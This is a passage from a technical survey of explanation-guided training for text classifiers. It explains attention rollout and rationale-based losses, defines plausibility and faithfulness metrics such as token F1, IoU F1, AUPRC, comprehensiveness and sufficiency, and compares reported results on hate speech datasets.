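**Perturbation scores** measure importance by changing the text and running the classifier again. Deleting "enchanting" from the example lowers the probability by 0.07, and deleting "but" lowers it by 0.22. These scores are easy to interpret, but testing every token in a 489-token review would take 489 extra runs at each training step. Ross and colleagues timed LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered copies of a text. It took 2.6 seconds per newsgroup post on a laptop, while a gradient took about half a millisecond. In 2007,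 Zaidan and colleagues had limited the computation by making only one altered copy for each highlight.

The table compares what each explanation loss asks for in the two-input example.

| Method | Score for "enchanting" | Score for "but" | Words the loss acts on | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | −0.91 | −1.81 | Words marked irrelevant | 0 |
| Saliency learning (Ghaeini and colleagues) | 0.045 | 0.090 | Highlighted words | Any positive value |
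| Input×Gradient (Ferreira and colleagues) | 0.045 | 0.090 | All words | 1 if highlighted, otherwise 0 |
| Integrated gradients (Liu and Avci) | 0.151 | 0.302 | Words on a list | 0 or 1, depending on the list |
| Contextual decomposition (Rieger and colleagues) | 1 | 2 | Words or groups the user selects | Set by the user, often 0 |

### Attention rollout, and local and global scores

Attention can also serve as a score for the whole network. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of all the layers. They first average the heads in each layer. Since each layer also adds its input to its output, they then mix the averaged table W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for each token keeping its own information:

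Â = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I, and R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

The row of R for the CLS token contains one score for each input token. In an invented two-layer network, "enchanting" gives 80% of its first-layer attention to "but" and 20% to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the CLS token gives 90% of its attention to "enchanting" and 10% to "but", so top-layer attention makes "enchanting" look nine times as important as "but". Rollout gives 0.27 to "enchanting", 0.23 to "but" and the other 0.50 to CLS itself. The scores for the two words are closer because much of what the CLS token collects from "enchanting" originally came from "but".

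Top-layer attention is a local score because it reads a single layer. Global scores, which include rollout, gradients, contextual decomposition and perturbation scores, follow information through the whole network. Other layers can bypass a local score, so Ferreira and colleagues tested whether guiding a global score changes the classifier more.

A global score such as rollout can still be wrong, because it treats attention weights as the proportions in which information mixes and ignores what the rest of each layer does to that information. In a small network that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, Abnar and Zuidema compared final-layer scores with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for ordinary attention. But in a compact version of BERT trained on film reviews, the correlation with gradients was only 0.13 for rollout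 and 0.09 for ordinary attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of what passes through attention, not an exact account of how the network's internal vectors change.

Rollout also doesn't depend on the label, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out in work on image classifiers. A word can therefore score highly whether it supports the predicted label or counts against it. In the review with a thin plot and an enchanting romance, "thin" could score as high as "enchanting". A loss that trains rollout to match the mask would push "thin" down even if the classifier had correctly learned that the word is negative.

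### Predicting the highlights first

*Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) uses rationales without supervising any attribution score. Its method, masked rationale prediction, has two stages. In the first, BERT receives a post with the rationale labels of some of its tokens and predicts the hidden labels. For "I hate this awful film", the input might show that "hate" is highlighted and "this" is not, and BERT would have to predict whether "awful" is. The software adds a learned vector to the token's vector for each visible label, and adds zeros where the label is hidden. The loss counts only the hidden labels.

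In the second stage, Kim and colleagues replace the component that predicts highlights with a new classification head and train the network on hate speech labels alone. This stage has no guidance weight to tune and does not require the prediction to depend on the words that annotators highlighted. The researchers hope the network will keep using what it learned about those words.

They were partly motivated by a flaw in the attention targets of Mathew and colleagues. If annotators highlight nearly every word of a hateful post, its target attention is spread almost evenly across the words, as it is for a normal post. With masked rationale prediction, the labels would be nearly all ones for the hateful post and all zeros for the normal one.

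On HateXplain, the method reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for BERT trained on labels alone and 69.8% for the attention guidance of Mathew and colleagues. When Kim and colleagues hid all the rationale labels in the first stage, so that BERT had to predict every highlight from the text alone, accuracy was 70.7%, so showing the network some of the labels seems to matter little. When BERT instead guessed hidden words in the posts during the first stage, without rationales, accuracy was 70.0%, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on the posts. The evidence for rationales is stronger in macro F1, which gives all three labels equal weight. The full method scored 69.9, compared with 67.5 for word guessing.

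The network's attention matched the highlights only slightly better than ordinary BERT's did, with a Token F1 of 50.4 against 49.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. This is unsurprising, since the training did not optimize attention to match the highlights.

### Learning the mask

Annotators are expensive and their highlights can be incomplete, so some researchers try to do without them. Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, presented a method called ALIGN at the AAAI conference in 2026. It works on images and trains two networks in turn. One, the masker, gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. It learns to choose an area from which the classifier can recognise the object with high confidence, while the rest of the image gives the classifier little to go on. Additional loss terms keep the area small and smooth. The other network is the classifier, which learns to predict the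 label and to match its own heatmap to the mask. (The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to locate the important regions of an image.)

The masker learns from the classifier which inputs are relevant. If the classifier relied on a grey square in the corner, the masker could lower its loss by selecting the square, and the classifier would then learn to focus on it even more. Ross and colleagues had earlier proposed a method without annotations that does the reverse. They train a classifier, mark the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and train another classifier that has to base its predictions on something else. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy. A person still has to judge which of the resulting classifiers has the best reasons.

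Hong and colleagues also offer evidence that poor guidance can be worse than none. They replaced the learned masks with outlines from the Segment Anything Model, a program that divides images into regions without information about the task. They write that this improved performance over training without guidance, but accuracy fell on six of the eight datasets, by between 0.1 and 2.9 percentage points. With the learned masks, accuracy rose on six of the eight.

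Hong and colleagues also tried using each pixel's brightness as the mask, which indicates almost nothing about where the object is. This gave higher accuracy than the Segment Anything outlines on six of the eight datasets, and higher accuracy than no guidance on four. An explanation loss may therefore sometimes improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to which parts of the input it trains the classifier to use.

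They argue on theoretical grounds that a mask that includes background leaves the classifier exposed to shortcuts, while a mask that omits part of the object deprives it of useful evidence. Text highlights could cause the same problems by including a misleading word or leaving out a useful one like "thin". But the experiments cover only photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so they do not show how much accuracy a text classifier would lose from a poor rationale.

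## How are plausibility and faithfulness measured?

Most papers on rationale guidance take their measures from the ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues. Its plausibility measures compare an explanation with the rationale mask, and its faithfulness measures are based on how the classifier's confidence changes when words are deleted from the text. DeYoung and colleagues hoped others would improve on these measures. Later papers have mostly kept the names but sometimes changed the formulas.

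### Selecting tokens

Researchers usually use attribution scores to select a set of tokens, then compare that set with a rationale mask. The table shows invented attention weights for the review that mentions the enchanting romance, with the comma removed to leave ten tokens.

| Token | The | plot | is | thin | but | the | romance | was | enchanting | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
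| Attention | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold selects every token with a score above a fixed value. Here, a threshold of 0.15 selects "but", "romance" and "enchanting", and a threshold of 0.08 adds "was". A top-k rule selects the k tokens with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average number of tokens that annotators highlighted per text in the dataset, which would be five or six for HateXplain.

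Both rules have drawbacks. Top-k selects the same number of tokens whether the annotators marked one word or twenty. The effect of a threshold depends on the length of the text, because attention weights sum to one. The average token gets 0.1 in a ten-token text but 0.002 in a 489-token film review.

The rule for selecting words can change the results considerably. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried both top-k selection and a threshold in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*. For integrated gradients on posts that mix Hindi and English, deleting the selected words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.41 with top-k and by 0.82 with a threshold. For Input×Gradient on HateXplain, top-k gave the larger drop, 0.63 against 0.35.

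### Token precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of selected tokens that annotators highlighted, and recall is the share of highlighted tokens that the explanation selects. Token F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Selecting three tokens in the example gets two right, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57. Selecting four gets three right, so all three measures are 0.75, even though the classifier and its attention are the same in both cases.

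Researchers then average the scores over many texts. Averaging the F1 scores of individual texts can give a lower result than computing F1 from the average precision and recall, but never a higher one. For example, if two posts both have a precision of 1 but have recalls of 1 and 0.2, their F1 scores are 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67. The F1 computed from their average precision and recall is 0.75. Eilertsen and colleagues report a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579 for SRA on the English posts. The harmonic mean of these averages is 0.716, but they report a token F1 of 0.651, as one would expect if F1 was computed for each post and then averaged.

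In a single text, recall divided by precision equals the number of selected tokens divided by the number of highlighted tokens. SRA's averages therefore suggest that it selects about three tokens for every five that annotators highlighted, which partly explains its high precision.

### IoU F1 and its cut-off

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. In the example, selecting three tokens gives 2/5, or 0.40, and selecting four gives 3/5, or 0.60. IoU F1 counts any IoU above a cut-off as a match. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, only the four-token selection matches.

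For whole masks, IoU contains the same information as token F1. If the explanation selects s tokens, annotators highlight h, and o tokens are in both sets, then

F1 = 2o / (s + h) and IoU = o / (s + h − o), so IoU = F1 / (2 − F1)

An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 2/3, so if each text has one selected set and one highlighted set, IoU F1 is the share of texts with a token F1 above 2/3. If every text in a test set improved from 0.64 to 0.69, token F1 would rise by 0.05 and IoU F1 would rise from 0 to 1. Scores vary more across real texts, so the effect is milder. When Eilertsen and colleagues raised the guidance weight from 0.05 to 100 on the Portuguese posts, token F1 rose by a third, from 0.574 to 0.771, while IoU F1 nearly doubled, from 0.387 to 0.751.

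DeYoung and colleagues compare spans (unbroken stretches of text) instead of whole masks. A selected span counts as a match if its IoU with any highlighted span exceeds 0.5, and they compute F1 from these matches. Selecting four tokens in the example produces two spans, "but" and "romance was enchanting". Only the second matches, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and IoU F1 is 0.67.

The span version penalises gaps heavily. Suppose the highlighted phrase is "the romance was enchanting" and an explanation selects every word except "was". All three selected tokens are correct, and token F1 is 0.86. But the gap splits the selection into "the romance" and "enchanting", whose IoUs with the highlighted phrase are 0.50 and 0.25. Neither exceeds the cut-off, so IoU F1 is zero. Such gaps can arise because people tend to highlight whole phrases, including small words that an attribution method may score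 low.

| Work | What it compares | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Selected spans with highlighted spans | F1 over matches above 0.5 |
| Mathew and colleagues | Selected spans with highlighted spans | F1 over matches above 0.5 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Attention with rationales, without specifying spans or whole masks | F1 over matches above 0.5 |
| *Disagreeing Rationales* | Whole masks | 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), according to its appendix |
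| Qureshi and colleagues | Selected words with every word that any annotator highlighted | IoU itself, without a cut-off |

Solving the equation above for F1 shows that the formula in *Disagreeing Rationales* is token F1 in another form. If the paper had used this formula, its results for the two measures would be identical, but they differ widely. It must therefore have used a different formula, and its main text mentions a cut-off that the printed one lacks.

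These results also suggest that the literature mixes the two versions of IoU F1. The paper repeats earlier figures of 0.504 for token F1 and 0.141 for IoU F1 for the masked rationale prediction of Kim and colleagues. It also reports retraining the method on all words that any annotator had highlighted, which gave a similar token F1 of 0.534 but an IoU F1 of 0.495. Computing IoU F1 over whole masks instead of spans would explain such a gap, although the different training masks may also have contributed. Eilertsen and colleagues compare SRA with the same earlier figures and with others from Mathew and colleagues, so their large gains in IoU F1 may partly reflect a change of measure.

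The link between IoU and F1 can also reveal inconsistencies. Qureshi and colleagues report a token F1 of 0.58 and an IoU of 0.33 for guided attention on HateXplain with top-k selection. If both were averages over the same texts and selections, the IoU would be at least 0.41.

### The score for selecting everything

An explanation that selects every token has a recall of 1. If annotators highlighted a share p of the text, its precision is p, so

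F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the example, p is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57, the same as the score for selecting the three tokens with the most attention. An SST sentence with ten of 22 tokens highlighted gives 0.63, while a film review with 33 of 489 tokens highlighted gives only 0.13. For HateXplain, the baseline is about 0.38. Short, heavily highlighted texts therefore make any method look good, and token F1 scores from different datasets are not comparable without this baseline.

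The next table shows the baselines the formula gives for datasets in ERASER, using the average share of highlighted tokens in the validation texts. The baselines are approximate because this share varies between texts. The last column shows the best token F1 that DeYoung and colleagues obtained on the test texts with models that extract snippets.

| Dataset | Task | Share highlighted | F1 for selecting everything | Best model |
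|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages | 7.1% | 0.13 | 0.134 |
| Movies, exhaustive highlights | Sentiment | 19.1% | 0.32 | 0.322 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 18.5% | 0.31 | 0.456 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 27.1% | 0.43 | 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | 25.6% | 0.41 | 0.701 |

On BoolQ and Movies, even the best model scored only about as well as highlighting the whole text would. IoU F1 is harder to inflate this way, because highlighting everything gives an IoU equal to the share of the text that annotators highlighted, which passes the cut-off only if it is more than half.

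### AUPRC and AUC

Measures based on ranking avoid the choice of a threshold or k. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision and recall over every possible threshold. One common way to calculate it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each highlighted token. In the example, the highlighted tokens rank first, third, fourth and seventh, which gives

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4 = 0.75

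AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted token outranks a randomly chosen unhighlighted one. This is true of 19 of the 24 possible pairs in the example, so AUC is 0.79. Random scores would average 0.5. (Papers on hate speech also use AUC to measure how well a classifier separates harmful posts from normal ones, which has nothing to do with explanations.)

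AUPRC has no such fixed chance level. DeYoung and colleagues measured chance on each dataset by assigning random scores to tokens, which gave an AUPRC of 0.259 on Movies and 0.594 on CoS-E. Attention scored 0.417 on Movies, which is clearly better than chance, and 0.606 on CoS-E, which is barely better.

A ranking measure such as AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores. If training doubles the attention on "enchanting" and shrinks the other weights in proportion, AUPRC stays the same, but a threshold might select different words. AUPRC can therefore disagree with the other measures. Across about ten versions of the hate speech classifiers in *Disagreeing Rationales*, the correlation between AUPRC and IoU F1 was 0.01 on the English posts and 0.35 on the Portuguese ones.

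### Why plausibility says nothing about reliance

All these measures take only two inputs, the explanation and the annotators' mask. Two classifiers with the same attention weights therefore get the same scores, even if one relies on the word "but" and the other on "enchanting".

DeYoung and colleagues make this point, and their results illustrate it. They used several methods to explain the same film review classifier. Attention agreed with the annotators better than LIME did, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.187, against 0.129 for attention. Because the classifier was the same, the difference in plausibility cannot come from a difference in the words it used.

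People who rate faithfulness without seeing how the model behaves are still judging plausibility. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, five people rated 40 explanations partly on whether the prediction would be likely to change without the highlighted words, but they did not see what the model predicted when those words were deleted.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Faithfulness tests run the classifier again on altered texts. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures:

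comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(selected words alone)

p is the probability of the label that the classifier predicted from the full text. Suppose p is 0.90 for the full text, 0.40 without the selected words and 0.85 with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop from 0.90 to 0.40, or 0.50, and sufficiency is the drop from 0.90 to 0.85, or 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depended on the selected words, and low sufficiency, because those words were enough to produce it. Some later papers define sufficiency as one minus the drop, so higher is better and this example would score 0.95.

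A comprehensiveness score can be low even when the selected words are relevant. If a review calls a film "enchanting" and "delightful", deleting just one of those words may barely change the prediction, because the other still supports it.

Both measures also depend on how many words the explanation selects. Selecting the whole text gives a perfect sufficiency of zero, and comprehensiveness is then the difference between the model's predictions for the full text and for an empty one. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the results after deleting or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and call this AOPC (area over the perturbation curve). In a 23-token post, 1% and 5% each amount to about one token or none.

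Raw drops in confidence are hard to compare between classifiers, because one that starts at 0.60 cannot lose as much confidence as one that starts at 0.90. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) normalises the drop by dividing it by the loss of confidence on a blank input. If the classifier in the example gives a blank input 0.30, the largest expected drop is 0.60. Normalised comprehensiveness is then 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, and normalised sufficiency is (0.60 − 0.05)/0.60, or 0.92. Higher is better for both. Ferreira and colleagues used normalised scores to check their attribution methods, and DecompX and ALTI performed best. Both trace how information from each token moves through the layers.

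Deleting random words also lowers a classifier's confidence, so the scores need a random baseline. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by that baseline, so 1 is chance level. On this scale, the comprehensiveness scores for DeYoung and colleagues' fact-checking classifier would be about 1.1 for attention and 6 for LIME.

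### Negative sufficiency

Sufficiency is negative if the classifier is more confident with the selected words alone than with the full text. SRA scored −0.013 on the English posts and −0.036 on the Portuguese ones. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rest of the text distracts the classifier.

The rest of the text may also contain real evidence against the label, such as "The plot is thin" in the film review. A classifier that takes this phrase into account should become more confident in the label when the phrase is removed, say from 0.90 to 0.94, which gives a sufficiency of −0.04. Ranking explanations as if lower were always better would reward the one that best excludes the counterevidence.

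Sufficiency can also be negative when the selection of words is meaningless. In DeYoung and colleagues' test on medical articles, randomly chosen words had a sufficiency of −0.026. The normalised version treats negative values as zero, so it doesn't reward them.

### The trouble with deleted words

Deleting "but", "romance", "was" and "enchanting" from the review leaves "The plot is thin the." The classifier was trained on complete reviews, so its training data probably contained nothing like this. Zhao and Aletras argue that a classifier is unlikely to use the same reasoning on such fragments as on full texts. A fall in confidence could mean that the classifier relied on the deleted words or only that the remaining text is strange.

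Comparison with random deletion helps only partly, because some deletions damage a text more than others. Removing scattered words may make a sentence ungrammatical even when removing a phrase of the same length would not. Another approach, ROAR, retrains the classifier on texts with words deleted, so that the test texts resemble its training data. But this tests a new classifier, which may have learned to use different words than the original classifier did.

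Zhao and Aletras propose a softer form of deletion that randomly sets some entries in each token's vector to zero instead of removing whole words. The token's attribution score is the probability of erasing each entry for **soft comprehensiveness** and of keeping it for **soft sufficiency**. With the attention weights in the example, soft comprehensiveness would erase about 230 of the 768 entries in BERT-base's vector for "enchanting" and about 15 for "is", while soft sufficiency would keep that many. *Disagreeing Rationales* uses a non-random version that multiplies the whole vector by the score or by one minus the score.

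The soft versions need no threshold or k, and they distinguish explanations that select the same words but weight them differently. However, a partly erased vector does not correspond to any real word, so the input is still unusual. Long texts are also a problem if the scores sum to one. In a review of 489 tokens, the average token would lose fewer than two of its vector's 768 entries in the comprehensiveness test and keep fewer than two in the sufficiency test.

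Zhao and Aletras counted how often each measure rated a real attribution method as more faithful than random scores. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time and ordinary comprehensiveness 39.4%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions did better on this test, but choosing at random would succeed half the time. Ties count as failures, which may account for some of the low figures, and some of the attribution methods may have been no better than random.

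*Noiser* (2025), a study of attribution in large language models, measures overall faithfulness by adding the two soft scores. But soft scores do not always rise with the ordinary ones. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, the correlation between them across classifiers was 0.41 for comprehensiveness on the English posts and 0.01 on the Portuguese ones. For sufficiency, it was negative in both languages, at −0.46 for English and −0.21 for Portuguese.

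Even a reliable deletion test measures different things depending on which words it removes. Removing the words an explanation selects tests whether the explanation is faithful, while removing the words annotators highlighted tests how much the classifier relies on human rationales. *Disagreeing Rationales* describes the first test in its main text, but the formulas in its appendix use the symbol for the human rationale, which would make them the second test. If a classifier relies on "but" and its explanation selects that word, but annotators did not highlight it, the classifier would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

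## How much does plausibility improve?

Reported changes in token F1, which runs from 0 to 1, range from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.77. Much of this variation depends on which explanation researchers score and what they compare it with. The largest gains come from scoring the same attention head that the explanation loss trained. When researchers score an attribution method that the loss did not train, the gains are all below 0.1. For example, *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) guided attention in hate speech classifiers for three languages but scored two other explanation methods. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) used a loss that trains no attribution method at all.

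Scores in the table are for the guided attribution unless the baseline column lists another method. The SRA scores use a guidance weight α of 10 unless the table gives another value.

| Work | Model | Dataset | Guided attribution | Baseline | Metric | Baseline score | Score with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | Recurrent network | HateXplain | Attention | Same network, unguided | Token F1 | 0.369 | 0.506 |
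| Mathew and colleagues | Recurrent network | HateXplain | Attention | Same network, unguided, both scored with LIME | Token F1 | 0.386 | 0.407 |
| Mathew and colleagues | BERT | HateXplain | Attention | Same network, unguided | Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.411 |
| Mathew and colleagues | BERT | HateXplain | Attention | Same network, unguided, both scored with LIME | Token F1 | 0.468 | 0.452 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | BERT | HateXplain | One attention head | Same head, unguided | Token F1 | 0.122 | 0.678 (α = 100) |
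| Eilertsen and colleagues | BERT | HateXplain | One attention head | Guided recurrent network | Token F1 | 0.506 | 0.651 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | BERT | HateXplain | One attention head | Guided recurrent network | IoU F1 | 0.222 | 0.539 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | BERT | HateXplain | One attention head | Unguided BERT attention | AUPRC | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | BERTimbau | HateBRXplain | One attention head | Same head, unguided | Token F1 | 0.000 | 0.771 (α = 100) |
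| Eilertsen and colleagues | BERTimbau | HateBRXplain | One attention head | SHAP on unguided PTT5 | Token F1 | 0.736 | 0.745 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | BERTimbau | HateBRXplain | One attention head | SHAP on unguided PTT5 | IoU F1 | 0.740 | 0.716 |
| Rehman and colleagues | XLM-R and MuRIL | Telugu | Attention | Same networks, unguided, average over two non-guided methods | Token F1 | 0.537 | 0.562 |
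| Rehman and colleagues | XLM-R and MuRIL | Hindi | Attention | As above | Token F1 | 0.358 | 0.360 |
| Rehman and colleagues | XLM-R and MuRIL | English | Attention | As above | Token F1 | 0.395 | 0.468 |
| Resck and colleagues | DistilBERT | HateXplain, without offensive posts | None | Same network, unguided, both scored with LIME | AUPRC | about 0.81 | about 0.82 |
| *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* | BERTimbau | HateBRMoralXplain | Attention | Same network, unguided | Token F1 | 0.846 | 0.896 |
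| Qureshi and colleagues | RoBERTa | HateXplain | Attention | None reported | Token F1 | – | 0.60 |

### Opposite results on HateXplain

In 2021, Mathew and colleagues guided the attention of two kinds of network. Eilertsen and colleagues reprint the scores next to those of SRA. One of the networks was recurrent, which means it reads a text word by word, here in both directions, and carries information from each word to the next. A single attention layer on top sets how much each word's vector counts in the prediction. Guidance raised this layer's token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506 and its AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841.

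In the other network, BERT, guidance made attention agree less with the annotators. Token F1 fell from 0.497 to 0.411 and AUPRC from 0.778 to 0.626. Highlighting every word would give a token F1 of about 0.38 on this dataset, only slightly below guided BERT's. BERT's attention can match highlights, since SRA later trained one BERT head to a token F1 of 0.651. The problem may have been Mathew and colleagues' target or their guidance weight, but the scores don't let us tell which.

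The scores for LIME, a non-guided method, changed much less. Token F1 rose from 0.386 to 0.407 for the recurrent network, less than a sixth of the gain in attention, and fell from 0.468 to 0.452 for BERT. LIME estimates each word's importance from the output of the whole network, so most of the improvement in the recurrent network's attention did not carry over to the network as a whole, at least as far as LIME can measure. LIME is also a noisy approximation, so differences of about 0.02 may not be meaningful.

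### The baselines behind SRA's gains

SRA reached a token F1 of 0.651 and an IoU F1 of 0.539 on HateXplain, and 0.745 and 0.716 on HateBRXplain. Eilertsen and colleagues write in their abstract that SRA is 2.4 times better in explainability than current baselines. This figure compares its IoU F1 on HateXplain with the 0.222 of the guided recurrent network, the best earlier model on that measure. That network also had the best earlier token F1, which SRA improved on by 29%. The 29% is the safer figure because IoU F1 exaggerates differences near its cut-off, and the earlier IoU scores may come from a stricter version of the measure.

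The recurrent network's attention was guided too, so even the 29% gain in agreement does not measure the effect of guidance. It compares two ways of guiding attention in two different kinds of network. SRA's token F1 is 0.154 higher than that of the unguided BERT attention of Mathew and colleagues.

The cleanest comparison is between the same head with and without guidance. On HateXplain, the head's token F1 was 0.122 at α = 0, 0.540 at α = 0.05 and 0.678 at α = 100. Its IoU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572. These gains are far too large to be due to chance, and they show that the head learns what the explanation loss directly trains it to do.

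But the unguided head is an easy baseline to beat. It wasn't chosen for how plausible its attention looked, and its score of 0.122 is well below the 0.38 for highlighting everything. In Portuguese, its token precision was zero, so it selected essentially none of the words annotators highlighted. Some of the improvement may come from moving attention off special tokens such as CLS, rather than from learning which words annotators highlight. Researchers could test this by removing the special tokens and rescaling the remaining weights before scoring the unguided head.

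The AUPRC results are less favourable to SRA. Its score on HateXplain is 0.753, below the 0.778 that Mathew and colleagues obtained from unguided BERT attention and the 0.841 from their guided recurrent network. Eilertsen and colleagues also tested other heads and layers, which scored between 0.746 and 0.759, so no version of SRA they tested reached the unguided baseline. They nevertheless interpret 0.753 as a sign that SRA ranks the highlighted words well.

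AUPRC depends only on how an explanation ranks the words, so unguided BERT may already have ranked the highlighted words about as well as SRA does. SRA's higher token F1 would then come largely from spacing the scores so that the selection rule picks a better number of words. A better threshold for the unguided attention might achieve some of the same gain without training on rationales. But the two AUPRC scores come from separate studies, and differences in test data or calculation could also explain a gap of 0.025.

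On HateBRXplain, SRA's main competitor is SHAP, an unguided method that estimates a word's contribution by comparing the classifier's output with and without it, in many combinations with other words. Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, who created the dataset, applied SHAP to several unguided classifiers. With PTT5, a Portuguese language model, SHAP reached a token F1 of 0.736 and an IoU F1 of 0.740. SRA scored 0.745 and 0.716, slightly better on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation of SRA's scores over five training runs.

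SRA does better when both methods use the same underlying network, BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT. SHAP on unguided BERTimbau scored 0.683 for token F1 and 0.660 for IoU F1, about 0.06 below SRA on both measures. On PTT5, SHAP found 84% of the highlighted words, but 28% of its selections were wrong, while SRA found 67% and only about 6% of its selections were wrong. A moderator who wants a short list of reliable words might prefer SRA, which also avoids the extra computation that SHAP needs. But these results show that a suitable explanation method can make an unguided classifier look about as plausible as a guided one.

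### Guided attention, scored with other methods

Rehman and colleagues collected word-level highlights for 4,492 Telugu, 6,004 Hindi and 6,334 English posts. They trained two multilingual BERT-style models, XLM-R and MuRIL, with and without guidance. They compute the guided attention by comparing each token's final vector with that of the CLS token, and the explanation loss falls as the weights on the highlighted words rise.

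They then scored the classifiers with LIME and a method of their own based on n-grams (sequences of one, two or three neighbouring words). This method runs the classifier on each n-gram alone and measures how far the output differs from the output for the whole text. A word's score is a weighted average of these differences over all the n-grams that contain it. The explanation loss trains neither LIME nor the n-gram scores, so any gain must come through a change in the classifier's output.

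The table shows how much guidance changed token F1 in each of their twelve comparisons.

| Language | XLM-R, LIME | XLM-R, n-grams | MuRIL, LIME | MuRIL, n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | +0.035 | +0.038 | +0.009 | +0.017 |
| Hindi | +0.006 | +0.006 | +0.004 | −0.007 |
| English | +0.078 | +0.067 | +0.065 | +0.082 |

The English gains are consistent across both networks and both methods, so guidance probably changed what the English classifiers respond to. The Hindi scores barely changed, and one fell from 0.418 to 0.412. IoU F1 rose in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 0.018. The researchers do not report variation between training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

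In Hindi, the choice of explanation method affected plausibility far more than guidance did. Switching from LIME to n-grams on the same unguided network raised token F1 by 0.088 for XLM-R and 0.106 for MuRIL, without changing the network's predictions.

Rehman and colleagues' headline scores are higher (0.623 for Telugu, 0.434 for Hindi and 0.513 for English), but they come from a longer procedure. After three passes through the data with human highlights, a second stage of training guides attention toward the words the n-gram method ranks highest. The final explanation then adds every word that Llama 3.1, a large language model, lists as hateful. Adding words can never lower recall, and Llama's words make the explanation more plausible, but they carry no information about how the classifier reached its prediction.

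The Telugu score also looks less impressive next to a baseline that highlights every word. The average Telugu comment has about 6.5 words and the average rationale has 3.1, so this baseline would get a token F1 of about 0.65, slightly above the best reported score. This estimate is rough because hateful comments may be longer than average. The same calculation gives about 0.30 for Hindi and 0.33 for English, so the scores for those languages are clearly better than the baseline.

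Rehman and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to label the posts and list the words that justified the label, without training it on their data. In English, it reached a token F1 of 0.461, compared with 0.389 to 0.409 for the unguided networks and 0.455 to 0.475 for the guided ones. A general language model can highlight the words that people would highlight about as well as a guided classifier can, but its list doesn't explain a separate classifier's decisions.

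### Accuracy against plausibility

Resck and colleagues wanted to improve explanations without training the explanation method. For each training text, their classifier also receives the highlighted words alone and two random selections of words from the same text. The added loss is

L_add = −log( exp(g(r)) / Σ_j exp(g(r_j)) )

where g is the classifier's score for the correct label before the softmax, r is the highlighted words, and the sum covers r and the two random selections. If the classifier gives all three the same score, the loss is log 3, or 1.10. In an invented example where it gives the highlighted words a score of 2 and each random selection 0.5, the loss falls to 0.37. Training therefore rewards the classifier for finding stronger evidence in the highlighted words than in other words from the text.

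The total loss is w₁ · L_cls + w₂ · L_add, where the two weights sum to one. Resck and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to find 30 pairs of weights that cover the range of possible compromises. They looked for Pareto-optimal models, meaning that no other model does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. They then measured each model's accuracy and the AUPRC of its LIME explanations.

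On HateXplain, the selected DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) gained 1.1 percentage points of AUPRC and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. About half of the test posts already had a perfect AUPRC, and the gain on the rest was 3.3 points.

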